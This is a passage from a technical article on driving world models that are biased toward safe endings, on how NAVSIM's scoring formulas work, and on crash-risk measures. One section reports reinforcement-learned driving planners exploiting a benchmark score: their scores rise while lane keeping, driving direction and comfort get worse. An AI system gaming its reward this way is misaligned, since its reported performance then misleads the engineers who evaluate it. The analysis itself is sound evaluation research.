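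Replanning protects less against a forecasting model's bias toward safe endings than against random errors. A random error may disappear a tenth of a second later, but a biased model tends to repeat its mistake in every cycle.

### Training on real crashes

The Wisconsin researchers built what they call a neutral world model, one that favours neither safe endings nor crashes. It is a video diffusion model that takes one front-camera image and a candidate trajectory and generates 25 frames covering about 4 seconds. Engineers can also prescribe how other road users will move by drawing boxes around them in future frames. A planner wouldn't know those movements in advance, so the researchers left the boxes out when they tested crash prediction.

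They trained the model on routine city driving from nuScenes, a public dataset, and on MM-AU, a collection of accident videos filmed from inside vehicles:

| Training clips | Original number | After repeating turns |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, routine driving | 7,700 | 11,500 |
| MM-AU, crashes | 6,194 | 9,630 |
| MM-AU, driving before the trouble began | 1,745 | 2,381 |

Turns made up only 12.6% of the original clips, so the researchers used each turning clip five times. Crashes account for 41% of the resulting mixture. The accident videos came without position data, so the researchers estimated each car's path from the images.

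They also changed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. An ordinary video loss counts every part of the picture equally, so a model can do well by getting the road and sky right while misplacing a pedestrian. The new loss multiplies the error in each cell of the model's compressed image by

$$W = 1 + m\,\bar{A}$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the boxes for that frame are available and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{A}$ is larger in cells that a road user occupies. Background cells keep a weight of about 1.

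The extra weight seems small. The researchers scale $\bar{A}$ so that its squares add up to 1 over the whole clip. Suppose a pedestrian covers 20 of the 2,560 cells in each of the 25 frames, and the weight is spread evenly over those 500 cells. Each cell gets an extra weight of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045, so an error there counts 4.5% more than the same error in the background. For a truck that covers 500 cells per frame, the increase is only 0.9%.

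The researchers compared versions of the model with and without this weighting on 158 nuScenes scenes, where they prescribed the other road users' movements. The weighted version followed the prescribed paths more closely, especially for pedestrians. The researchers did not report whether the weighting helps the model predict crashes on its own.

### Forecasts from the last two seconds before a crash

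For the main test, the researchers used 100 MM-AU accidents that involved the car carrying the camera and had been left out of training. They started forecasts about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before each impact. Each model received the image at the start time and the path the car actually took. Viewers who did not know which model had generated each video recorded whether it showed a collision.

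At 0.5 seconds, the neutral model produced a collision in 86% of scenes, compared with 9% for Vista and 12% for GEM. Vista and GEM did worse the earlier they started. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* plots results for the earlier starts but gives exact rates only for 0.5 seconds.

The videos generated by Vista and GEM avoided the crashes in several ways. Most often, the car in the video slowed, stopped or otherwise left the path it was supposed to follow. In other videos, the vehicle ahead moved in step with the camera car, so the gap never closed, or the scene froze. Together, these failures accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for each model. In one accident, a van crossed the car's path and the two collided. The van vanished in Vista's video, and the car stopped in GEM's.

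A video that leaves the path the planner specified shows the outcome of a different candidate. If the planner specifies driving on and the video shows braking, the planner may give driving on the safety score for braking. But this failure could also come from poor control over the video rather than a lack of crashes in the training data, so survivorship bias may not explain every missed collision.

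The neutral model's advantage at 0.5 seconds is far too large to be due to chance, but its practical value is limited. At 10 m/s, a car half a second from a stationary obstacle is 5 m away. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop and would still hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s. A warning at 2 seconds, 20 m away, would leave room to stop. The rates for 1.5 and 2 seconds therefore matter more for preventing crashes, but they don't measure the risk of a crash beyond the planning horizon.

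The test inputs may also have revealed the crash to the neutral model. Each model received the car's position at four later moments, the first about 0.8 seconds after the start of the forecast. When the forecast starts half a second before impact, all four positions come after the crash. A crash often stops a car abruptly or knocks it off course, and a model trained on thousands of crash clips could learn to recognize this pattern. The researchers smoothed the paths, which would blur the pattern but might not hide it. A planner's candidate trajectory does not contain this pattern.

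The neutral model had also trained on other videos from the same collection, and the researchers don't report a version trained without the crash clips. The comparison with Vista and GEM therefore can't separate the effect of the crash data from the effects of familiar-looking footage and other differences between the models.

### Choosing between two trajectories

The researchers next used the forecasts to choose between candidates, which also removes the hint. Their program generates one video per candidate, detects road users in each frame and estimates their distance from the ego vehicle. It then calculates

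$$R = S \cdot \frac{5T + 5P + 2C}{12}$$

and picks the candidate with the highest $R$. All four terms run from 0 to 1:

- $S$ is 1 if nobody comes within 0.5 m of the ego vehicle. Otherwise it is $0.5\,t/4$, where $t$ is the time in seconds until that happens, so a conflict after 2 seconds cuts the score to a quarter.
- $T$ falls if anyone comes within 1 m, and falls further the sooner this happens.
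- $P$ rewards progress, unless a forecast of simply carrying on shows a conflict. In that case it rewards slowing down.
- $C$ rewards gentle acceleration and braking.

A missed conflict therefore leaves the score for driving on too high and also makes $P$ penalize braking. In one scene with a pedestrian dummy crossing the road, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 with the neutral model's forecasts. With Vista's forecasts, the scores were 0.75 and 0.59, so the same formula selected driving on.

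For a larger test, the researchers took 200 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark in which one of two planners, ExploreVLA or AutoVLA, produced a trajectory that scored above 90 out of 100 and the other produced one that scored below 20. Each planner scored higher in half of the scenes. Choosing between the trajectories with the neutral model gave an average score of 78.3, compared with 63.7 for Vista and 95.9 for always picking the better trajectory.

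These averages imply that the neutral model chose correctly in roughly four out of five scenes and Vista in about three out of five. The neutral model still picked a failing trajectory about 40 times. Its advantage over Vista would also be much smaller over all of NAVSIM, because the choice matters less when both trajectories succeed or both fail.

The last test used a Ford electric van on a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, in February and March 2026. A human drove at about 2 to 4 m/s while staff pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the van's path. The six trials included dry and snowy conditions, two outfits for the dummy, and crossings in front of and behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the researchers took five images from before the dummy began to cross and five from after. They asked each model to choose between driving on and braking, and counted the human driver's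 action as correct.

| Images | Correct action | Neutral model | Vista |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 before the crossing | Drive on | 27 correct | 30 correct |
| 30 during the crossing | Brake | 30 correct | 9 correct |

The neutral model made three errors, each time braking slightly early, on the last image before the dummy moved. Vista's errors would have sent the van towards the pedestrian.

However, the models never controlled the van. They only scored saved images afterwards, and ten images from one trial are too similar to count as ten independent tests. The speeds were also low. A van at 4 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 1.6 m, so the trials show that the model can recognize a pedestrian entering the van's path, but they don't show whether it can predict a distant danger.

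The model is also too slow to use while driving. Generating one video took about 23 seconds on a single graphics processor. Comparing two candidates takes about 69 seconds because it requires three videos, one for each candidate and one for carrying on. The camera covers only the area in front of the car, so the model can't predict a vehicle approaching from outside that view.

### Other ways to supply the missing crashes

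Other researchers had already reported the same bias and tried to correct it with artificial crashes. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, combined real recordings with 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA, including many in which a program chose the steering and speed at random. They then ran a test much like the Wisconsin one, on 300 NAVSIM scenes where one planner succeeded and another failed:

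| Method of choosing | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Vista | 59.2 |
| Averaging the two planners' outputs | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulator clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim with simulator clips | 74.1 |
| Always picking the better trajectory | 94.2 |

The ReSim paper compares results with and without the simulator clips, a kind of comparison missing from the Wisconsin paper. The clips added 4.4 points, but ReSim already beat Vista by 10.5 points without them. If the same holds for the neutral model, much of its lead over Vista may come from something other than crash data, although the two teams used different scenes and planners.

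Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AD-R1*, found what they call an "optimistic bias" in models that predict which parts of the space around the car are occupied. Such a model might predict that a pedestrian disappears when the car is told to drive at them, or that grass turns into asphalt when the car is told to drive onto a lawn. They took safe nuScenes recordings, redirected the ego vehicle into other road users or walls or off the road, and calculated what the scene would look like from the new path.

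They then measured how far the predicted and actual occupied space overlapped around the ego vehicle's path, where 100% is a perfect match. Two models trained only on safe driving reached 14% and 21%, and their own model reached 46%. The same method produced both the training crashes and the test crashes, which favours their model.

Their experiment with a planner is stronger evidence that optimism does harm. They trained an existing planner inside a world model, which rewarded or penalized the trajectories it tried. The planner's NAVSIM score started at 88.1. Training in an optimistic world model lowered it to 85.3, while adding the artificial crashes to the world model's own training data raised it to 89.1. Further changes brought it to 89.8. But the planner's collision rate fell only from 1.8% to 1.6%, so most of the higher score must reflect other aspects of driving.

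In all of these studies, training on unsafe driving improves the forecasts, but each source of crash data has a weakness. Real accident videos show how people and vehicles behave in a crash, but the car's exact path is uncertain. A simulator gives exact paths, but its scenes look different from real streets. In the edited recordings, other road users don't react to the ego vehicle's new path, which may go straight through a wall.

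Using a world model to rewrite a recording can make its forecasts too optimistic again. Suppose a recording shows a car emerging from a side street while the ego vehicle drives slowly, and an engineer wants to know what would have happened if the ego vehicle had accelerated. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that the usual method gives the model only the start of the recording and the new trajectory. These inputs don't show that the other car will emerge, so the model may leave it out and predict a safe ending where there should have been a crash.

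Zhang and colleagues confirmed the problem in CARLA, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action. Two world models failed to match the true result. Giving the models evidence from the rest of the recording recovered much of what they had missed. A planner on the road can't use this fix because it requires evidence from events that haven't happened yet. The fix could help engineers produce training data, although Zhang and colleagues tested it only over short periods in which other road users don't respond to the changed action.

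Testing a forecast for an untried action also requires a simulator. *BranchDrive* (2026) provides a dataset in which the ego vehicle carries out several actions from each starting situation in CARLA. Researchers can compare a model's forecast for each action with the simulated outcome.

### Predicting crashes that do not happen

Adding crashes to the training data can also make a model too pessimistic, in which case $k$ in the formula above is larger than 1. Suppose the new data make crashes 1,000 times as common, relative to safe endings, as they are on the road. A conflict that ends in a crash once in 1,000 times then has a learned crash probability of about 50%, and the car brakes hard for a small risk. A scene with a true risk of one in a billion has a learned risk of about one in a million, which is still safe, so the distortion matters most in doubtful situations.

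The Wisconsin researchers checked for this error with 150 clips without crashes, 50 from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes. They used the MM-AU clips to see whether the model had simply learned to associate dashcam footage with accidents.

| Model | Crash predicted 0.5 s before a real one | Crash predicted in safe MM-AU clips | Crash predicted in safe nuScenes clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | 86% | 8% | 1% or less |
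| Vista | 9% | 2% | 1% or less |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 1% or less |

The gap between 86% and 8% shows that the neutral model responds to what is happening in the scene and not just to the type of footage. But the 8% is four clips out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The nuScenes result is also uncertain, because a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 clips.

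Even a false alarm rate of 1% would be a problem in a car, because nearly all driving is safe. Suppose one in every 10,000 moments that a planner checks is half a second from a crash. For every 10,000 moments, the model would correctly predict about 0.86 crashes and falsely predict about 100, so more than 99% of its warnings would be false.

The safe clips were also mostly easy cases. The MM-AU clips came from before anything unusual had happened, and the researchers didn't select either group for near misses, where a model trained on crashes seems most likely to go wrong. The van trials ease this concern slightly. When the dummy was already crossing, the neutral model consistently scored braking above driving on, so it did not treat every action as equally bad.

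Yan and colleagues found that adding too many artificial crashes to the training data made the planner perform worse. When they raised the share from 20% to 50%, the overlap around the ego vehicle's path barely changed, from 45.9% to 46.1%, but the planner's NAVSIM score fell from 89.8 to 87.4. They attribute the drop to the simplified physics of the artificial crashes, which made the rest of the predicted scene less accurate. Excessive caution could also have contributed, but they don't report how often the model predicted crashes that didn't happen.

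A model that generates realistic video can still make either error. The neutral model matched or beat Vista and GEM on standard measures of video quality, but those measures are weak evidence of whether a model predicts a crash at the right time. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), a position paper, argues more broadly that even an accurate, realistic model may miss evidence that should change what the car is doing now.

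A planner needs a calibrated forecast. If a model assigns a 10% chance of a crash to many situations, about 10% of them should end in one, and the same should hold for every other probability. Engineers can check this by grouping forecasts by probability and counting the crashes in each group. If they know $k$, they can also correct a biased forecast by dividing its odds by $k$. But $k$ is hard to measure and probably differs between kinds of crash, since a collection of accident videos may contain too many rear-end collisions and too few pedestrian ones.

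The Wisconsin tests don't measure calibration, because the neutral model made only one video per input, and a single video either shows a crash or doesn't. Estimating a probability would take many videos. Making a hundred for a single candidate would take about 39 minutes, and even that would be too few to reliably distinguish the two plans for passing the van. If passing immediately has a 1% crash probability, there is a 37% chance that none of its hundred videos shows a crash, and the planner would then rate it no more dangerous than waiting.

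## Scoring the futures

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast gives the planner only sequences of states. To choose between them, the planner needs a scorer, a program that assigns each sequence a number. The NAVSIM benchmark's scorer is a good example to study because its formula is public and many engineers now train planners to maximize its score.

### From 41 states to five subscores

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) took its scorer from PDM-Closed, which uses it to choose among 15 candidate trajectories. To score a 4-second trajectory, a simulated controller steers a simple model of a car along it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. At ten steps per second, this produces 41 states, including the first (*FlowR2A*, 2026).

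The scorer first checks for collisions. It draws a rectangle around the ego vehicle and every other road user in each state and checks whether any rectangles overlap. Hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian gives 0, hitting a static object gives 0.5, and no collision gives 1. The scorer ignores collisions it classifies as not the ego vehicle's fault, such as those that happen while the ego vehicle is standing still. It can also miss a brief contact, because two cars approaching each other at a combined 20 m/s move 2 m closer between checks.

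The drivable-area check gives 1 if the ego vehicle's whole outline stays within the area mapped as road, including the oncoming lane, and 0 otherwise.

The scorer measures progress by dividing the distance the ego vehicle covers along its route by the distance PDM-Closed covers in the same scene without crashing or leaving the road, and it caps the result at 1.

The comfort score is 1 if the car stays within a set of limits and 0 if it exceeds any of them. According to *iPad* (2025), which presents a learned planner, the limits include accelerations of 4.89 m/s² sideways, 2.40 m/s² when speeding up and 4.05 m/s² when braking, and a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 8.37 m/s³. The hard swerve from the sampled curves, which moves the car 3 m sideways in 2 seconds, stays within the sideways limit at 4.3 m/s². But its jerk reaches 22.5 m/s³, so a car that followed the curve exactly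 would fail. If the car makes the same move over 3 seconds, the jerk peaks at 6.7 m/s³ and the car passes. Planners rarely fail this check. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, found comfort failures in 0.14% of their NAVSIM evaluations.

### Time to collision

The remaining subscore uses time to collision, which is how long it would take two road users to touch if both kept their current speed and heading. For two vehicles in line, it is

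$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_c}$$

where $d$ is the gap between them and $v_c$ is the speed at which the gap is closing. If the gap isn't closing, the time to collision is infinite. When paths cross at an angle, a program moves both outlines forward until they overlap. NAVSIM's scorer makes this calculation in every state. It gives 0 if the time ever falls below 1 second, the threshold listed in *iPad*, and 1 otherwise.

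This measure can mislead in both directions:

| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Subscore | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling up behind the van | 1.8 m | 2 m/s | 0.9 s | 0 | Gentle braking stops the car within 1 m |
| Following a car at 90 km/h | 5 m | 0 m/s | Infinite | 1 | The car ahead brakes, and the two collide 1.5 s later |
| Passing the van, 4 s into the plan | 40 m | 20 m/s | 2 s | 1 | The two cars meet head-on 2 s later if neither brakes |

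In the second row, the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes equally hard one second later. Time to collision does not reflect the danger because it is calculated as if both vehicles kept a constant speed. It also leaves out stopping distance, so a harmless approach at walking pace gets the worst subscore.

The calculation in the third row is correct, but the 1-second threshold is too short for cars approaching head-on. If both drivers take a second to react and then brake at 5 m/s², they need all 40 m to stop.

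### The first NAVSIM score

NAVSIM combines the five subscores as follows:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is the subscore for no at-fault collision, DAC is drivable-area compliance, EP is progress, and C is comfort. TTC is a subscore of 0 or 1 based on time to collision. The weights 5, 5 and 2 come from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan contest.

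NAVSIM scores each scene separately and then averages the results, so applying its scoring formula to the average subscores can give a different result from the average score. TransFuser, an older learned planner, has average subscores of 97.7 for collisions, 92.8 for drivable area, 79.2 for progress, 92.8 for time to collision and 100 for comfort. The formula gives 80.1 for these averages, but TransFuser's actual score is 84.0. A car that leaves the road also gets no credit for progress in that scene, so applying the formula to averages counts the same failure twice.

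Now suppose the ego vehicle has slowed to walking pace just behind the van. It has four candidates, with invented subscores, and all of them stay on the road:

| Candidate | No collision | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at once with a near miss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Stop behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Slow down, then pass | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
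| Pass at once and hit the oncoming car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The planner chooses to slow down and then pass, which is sensible. But if that candidate were missing, it would have no preference between waiting and almost hitting an oncoming car. Progress and time to collision have the same weight in the average, so full marks for one exactly make up for a zero in the other. Equal weights for all three averaged terms would leave both candidates at 2/3. (The *NAVSIM* paper reports that equal weights also left the top three places in the 2024 NAVSIM contest unchanged.)

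A small change can make the planner choose the near miss over the safer option of stopping. If the ego vehicle has to brake at more than 4.05 m/s² to stop, it also loses the comfort points, and the score for stopping falls to 5/12, or 0.42, below that of the near miss.

A zero in any multiplied term makes the whole score zero, so the collision scores 0 whatever its other subscores are. If engineers also multiplied by the time-to-collision subscore, stopping would score 2/7, slowing and passing would score 4/7, and the near miss would score 0. But the near miss would then rank no higher than a crash, so a planner with no better option could choose the crash. The collision term has a similar weakness because it ignores impact speed.

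The reward function in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* has the same structure, with averaged terms that can offset one another.

Ties also occur in practice. Zhu and colleagues examined the candidate trajectories that the planner DiffusionDrive v2 generated in 450 difficult scenes. In 274 of those scenes, several candidates shared the top score even though some had much less smooth steering than others.

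The table assumes that the reference planner gets past the van, but none of PDM-Closed's candidates can. If neither the reference nor the tested planner covers more than 5 m, the scorer gives full marks for progress to any plan that doesn't fail a multiplied term. A car that stayed behind the van would then score 1, the maximum.

The immediate pass from the start of the van scene also scores 1, because its head-on crash comes 2 seconds after the simulation ends.

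### What the extended score changed

In the first score, driving on the wrong side of the road costs nothing. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, corrected this in the second version of NAVSIM:

$$\text{extended score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,(\text{TTC} + \text{EP}) + 2\,(\text{HC} + \text{EC} + \text{LK})}{16}$$

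The formula has two new multiplied terms, DDC for driving in the legal direction and TLC for obeying traffic lights. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), DDC is 1 if the car travels less than 2 m in an oncoming lane within one second, 0.5 if it travels 2 to 6 m, and 0 if it travels farther. Distance traveled in junctions doesn't count.

Lane keeping (LK) is a new averaged term. A car fails it by staying more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane for 2 seconds. Two terms replace the old comfort term. History comfort (HC) joins the plan to the last 1.5 seconds of recorded driving and applies the comfort limits to the combined motion (*Drive-JEPA*, 2026). Extended comfort (EC) checks that consecutive plans agree.

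Under these rules alone, a car that passed the van at 6 m/s or more would score 0. Cao and colleagues therefore added an exception. If the human driver in the recording broke the same rule, the scorer ignores the violation. One of their examples is a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get around a static obstacle. The scores for the van now depend on what the recorded driver did:

| Candidate | Recorded driver passed the van | Recorded driver waited |
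|---|---|---|
| Pass at once at 6 m/s, with a near miss | 11/16 = 0.69 | 0 |
| Stop behind the van | 11/16 = 0.69 | 11/16 = 0.69 |
| Slow down, then pass at 4 m/s | 13/16 = 0.81 | 0.5 × 11/16 = 0.34 |

The near miss still scores the same as stopping if the driver passed, and stopping scores highest if the driver waited, even where passing slowly would have been safe. The exception also applies to the whole scene, so a planner that stayed in the oncoming lane long after passing the van would also avoid the penalty.

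Cao and colleagues also made the other vehicles react to the ego vehicle by following a simple rule for keeping their distance, but pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements.

### Scorers that learn from the rules

NAVSIM's scorer can't run in a car because it uses recorded future positions. PDM-Closed replaces them with a constant-velocity forecast. Many newer planners use a learned scorer, a network that predicts the rule-based scorer's score for a candidate from current sensor data.

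To train a scoring network, engineers run the rule-based scorer on many candidates in recorded scenes, where the future is known. The network receives only the sensor data and the candidate, and training brings its output closer to the rule-based result. Before the car drives, engineers have therefore already done the slow work of simulating the car and checking 41 states per candidate. On the road, the network can rate every candidate in a single pass.

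*Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains nine small networks, one for each term in the extended score, and combines their outputs with the official formula. It leaves the planner that proposes the candidates unchanged. Training took less than an hour on one GPU.

For the eight terms that they treat as pass or fail, the training error is

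$$-(1-p)^2 \log p$$

where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. The factor $(1-p)^2$ reduces the influence of easy cases. A case with $p = 0.9$ has a factor of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a case with $p = 0.5$. This keeps the many obviously safe candidates from drowning out the rare failures.

Borderline cases are still hard to learn because moving a trajectory by a few centimetres can change its label from 1 to 0, and good planners propose few trajectories near that boundary. Of the proposals from the planner MeanFuser, 8.4% failed the collision check and 8.9% left the road. Li, Zhang and colleagues created more borderline examples by shifting human trajectories towards the edge of the road or the vehicle ahead. Some of the shifted trajectories stopped 0.5 m short of that vehicle, and others overlapped it by 0.2 to 1 m.

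The results on the first NAVSIM score were mixed:

| How MeanFuser's trajectory was chosen | No collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 98.6 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| With a learned scorer | 98.2 | 98.0 | 93.8 | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| With borderline examples added | 98.3 | 98.3 | 93.7 | 85.1 | 89.9 |

The total rose by 0.9 points because the car stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but the subscores for collisions and time to collision both fell. The borderline examples added only 0.2 points, so most of the gain came from having a separate scorer.

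### How planners exploit a scorer's errors

A planner that picks the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one that the scorer has overrated. Suppose one good candidate should score 0.75, all the others should score 0.5, and the scorer adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10 poor candidates, the most overrated one scores about 0.65 on average, so the good candidate usually still scores highest. With 1,000 poor candidates, the most overrated one scores about 0.82 on average, so the planner usually picks a poor one. Real errors aren't independent, because similar trajectories tend to have similar errors, but scoring more candidates still gives the planner more chances to pick an overrated one.

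*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a search method called TOAD. TOAD starts from the planner's choice and generates 64 variations of its acceleration and turning. It keeps the eight highest-scoring variations, generates new ones around them, and repeats.

Xu and colleagues found that searching with scorers trained on a fixed vocabulary of trajectories gave worse results than not searching. These scorers had ranked the trajectories in their vocabulary well, but became unreliable when the search moved away from them. A scorer trained on freely generated trajectories worked, but Xu and colleagues still penalized trajectories that strayed far from the planner's own proposal, because the scorer might overrate them.

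With these precautions, the search improved all seven planners tested. On a difficult set of scenes, it raised the extended score of the planner presented in *iPad* from 34.7 to 49.8, and that of DrivoR, the strongest planner tested on those scenes, from 54.6 to 56.3. Searching against a learned scorer can therefore improve a planner, as long as the search stays where the scorer is accurate.

A learned scorer that copied the rules perfectly would also copy their gaps. Zhu and colleagues showed one such gap in the first NAVSIM score, using 42 pairs of trajectories that were almost identical in every respect the score covered. In each pair, one trajectory travelled in the correct direction and the other went the wrong way, for an average of 8.8 m. The average scores differed by about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

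They then looked for the same problem in planners that engineers had improved with reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever earns a high reward. ReCogDrive and NoRD used the first NAVSIM score as the reward, and Qwen-Drive used a variant of it. DiffusionDrive v2 also used reinforcement learning, but Zhu and colleagues compared it with an earlier release, so other changes may have contributed. ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive v2 first appeared in 2025, and the other two in 2026. The first score includes none of the properties in the last three columns:

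| Planner | First NAVSIM score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | History comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (smaller version) | 86.3 → 90.5 | 99.3 → 98.2 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 98.3 → 97.7 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 88.1 → 90.9 | 99.4 → 98.5 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 98.4 → 89.1 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 99.6 → 99.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 98.2 → 97.8 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 96.7 → 98.2 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 95.7 → 97.7 |

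Three of the planners scored higher while getting worse at things the score left out. NoRD improved on everything, so these side effects aren't inevitable. Zhu and colleagues point out that NoRD started from a much lower score and had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed list of trajectories taken from human driving, which may have kept it from finding stranger ones.

The simulated controller also smooths out a jerky plan before the motion is scored, so a planner can produce jerky plans without losing points. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this matters in 288 difficult scenes, with the planner replanning every half second. In one version, the simulated controller followed each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator put the car exactly at the position planned for half a second later.

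With the controller, reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's score from 0.70 to 0.83 and reduced its road departures from 66 to 27. Under playback, the same training lowered its score from 0.79 to 0.40 and increased its road departures from 26 to 111. Both versions of ReCogDrive also improved with the controller and got worse under playback, while NoRD improved in both cases.

Replanning seems to be part of the explanation. In an earlier playback run, 83% of Qwen-Drive's plans predicted that the car would slow down between half a second and one second ahead. But the car carried out only the first half second of each plan, and the next plan usually set a higher speed than the previous one had predicted. This happened at every replanning step in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with one scene before reinforcement learning. The car could therefore keep going too fast even though each plan looked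 cautious.

The playback results show that the gain can depend on the controller used in training, and a real car's controller will differ from the simulated one. They don't predict how often these planners would leave a real road, because no real car jumps to its planned position.

### A risk score that disagrees with the collision rate

*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes FutureRisk, a continuous score meant to replace pass-or-fail checks. It rates a completed trajectory from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). Calculating the score requires knowing how everyone actually moved, so researchers can use it to evaluate planners, but a vehicle can't use it to choose a trajectory on the road.

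For each nearby road user, FutureRisk first calculates how much time the ego vehicle should have in hand:

$$\tau = t_{\text{react}} + \frac{v_c}{a} + \epsilon$$

Here $t_{\text{react}}$ is the reaction time, $v_c$ is the closing speed, $a$ is the available braking, and $\epsilon$ is a margin for uncertainty. With a reaction time of 1 second, braking of 5 m/s² and no extra margin, two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s need 5 seconds, whereas NAVSIM's threshold is 1 second at any speed.

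A network then adjusts this time to the situation but can at most halve or double it. Another network estimates when a collision or an unusually hard evasive manoeuvre will occur. FutureRisk combines the two into a risk $R_j$ for each road user $j$, which a third learned adjustment refines, and then into a total:

$$R = 1 - \prod_j (1 - R_j)$$

Risks of 0.3 and 0.2 from two road users, for example, give a total of $1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$.

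Luo and colleagues tested FutureRisk on DeepAccident, a dataset with labelled collisions. Given one trajectory with a collision and one without, FutureRisk rated the collision as riskier 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best older measure. It also changes more smoothly. When they moved the ego vehicle's path sideways in one crash, a score based on overlap dropped from 1 to 0 over 2 cm, while FutureRisk never changed by more than 0.019 between neighbouring positions. But its changes over the full 6 m added up to only 0.19, so it barely separated a crash from a pass with ample room.

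FutureRisk and the plain collision rate both ranked TCP safest and AD-MLP second among four planners compared in scenes from Bench2Drive. Each planner had 15 clips, except TCP, which had 13. FutureRisk ranked UniAD third, with an average risk of 0.382 compared with 0.423 for VAD, but VAD had the lower collision rate.

Luo and colleagues attribute the disagreement almost entirely to one clip. UniAD crashes after 0.6 seconds, and FutureRisk gives it a risk of 0.962. VAD doesn't collide with anyone during the 4-second clip, but the gap to another road user shrinks from 57.8 m to 3.4 m and is still closing at about 4 m/s, and FutureRisk gives it a risk of 0.975. VAD's run counts as safe under the collision rate and under a version of time to collision that registers only contact within the clip. The clip is too short to tell whether VAD would have stopped in time.

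The clip explains less of the gap in average risk between VAD and UniAD than Luo and colleagues suggest. They remove it only from VAD's average, which falls to 0.383, close to UniAD's 0.382. UniAD's average still includes a risk of 0.962 from the same clip. Without the clip, VAD averages about 0.38 and UniAD about 0.34, so the gap is as large as before. The clip mainly affects the collision rate, where it counts as a crash for UniAD but not for VAD.

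With 15 clips, a single crash changes the collision rate by almost 7 percentage points. A planner that crashed in 5 of them could have a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 62% in scenes of this kind. UniAD and VAD drove the same clips, so the useful evidence comes from those in which only one of them crashed. Even if the same planner crashed in all of those, it would take at least six to make chance an unlikely explanation. TCP's first place is also uncertain, because its average leaves out two clips that the others had to drive. The comparison shows that a risk score and a collision rate can give conflicting results for the same drive, but it can't establish which of the four planners is safest.

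## States that look safe but cannot be escaped

The clip in which VAD avoided a collision ended with 3.4 m between the car and another road user, and the gap was still closing at about 4 m/s. If the other road user was standing still and the car braked at once at 5 m/s², the car would stop after 1.6 m. If the car took a second to react, it would need 5.6 m and hit them. In the second case, a crash was already coming when the clip ended, although the clip contained no collision.

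Fraichard and Asama (2003), in *Inevitable collision states*, define an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever the robot does next. As a formula, $x$ is such a state if

$$\forall\, u(\cdot)\;\;\exists\, t \ge 0:\quad \xi_x^{u}(t) \in \mathcal{F}(t)$$

Here $u(\cdot)$ is a complete sequence of future steering, braking and acceleration that the vehicle can perform. $\xi_x^{u}(t)$ is the state at time $t$ if the vehicle starts in $x$ and follows that sequence, and $\mathcal{F}(t)$ is the set of states that are collisions at time $t$. One escape manoeuvre is enough to show that a state is not an inevitable collision state.

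When a collision is unavoidable, different manoeuvres may lead to different collisions. Suppose a stopped car blocks the ego vehicle's lane, too close for it to stop in time, with a lorry alongside on the left and a barrier on the right. The ego vehicle will hit the car if it brakes and the lorry or the barrier if it swerves. A planner that considered one obstacle at a time would find a way to avoid each one, even though no manoeuvre avoids all three.

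The result also depends on the assumed road grip and how other vehicles will move. From the same state, a vehicle may be able to avoid a crash on a dry road but not on a wet one.

### A four-second plan on a wet road

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a wet road, where it can brake at 4 m/s², and its brakes take effect after a delay of 0.5 seconds. With speed $v$, delay $\delta$ and braking $a$, it needs the following distance to stop:

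$$v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15 + 112.5 = 127.5 \text{ m}$$

A planner with a 4-second horizon looks only 120 m ahead at this speed. If a stationary obstacle blocks the lane, the planner first predicts a collision when the obstacle is 120 m away. The car covers 15 m before the brakes take effect and has 105 m left. If it can only brake, it hits the obstacle at

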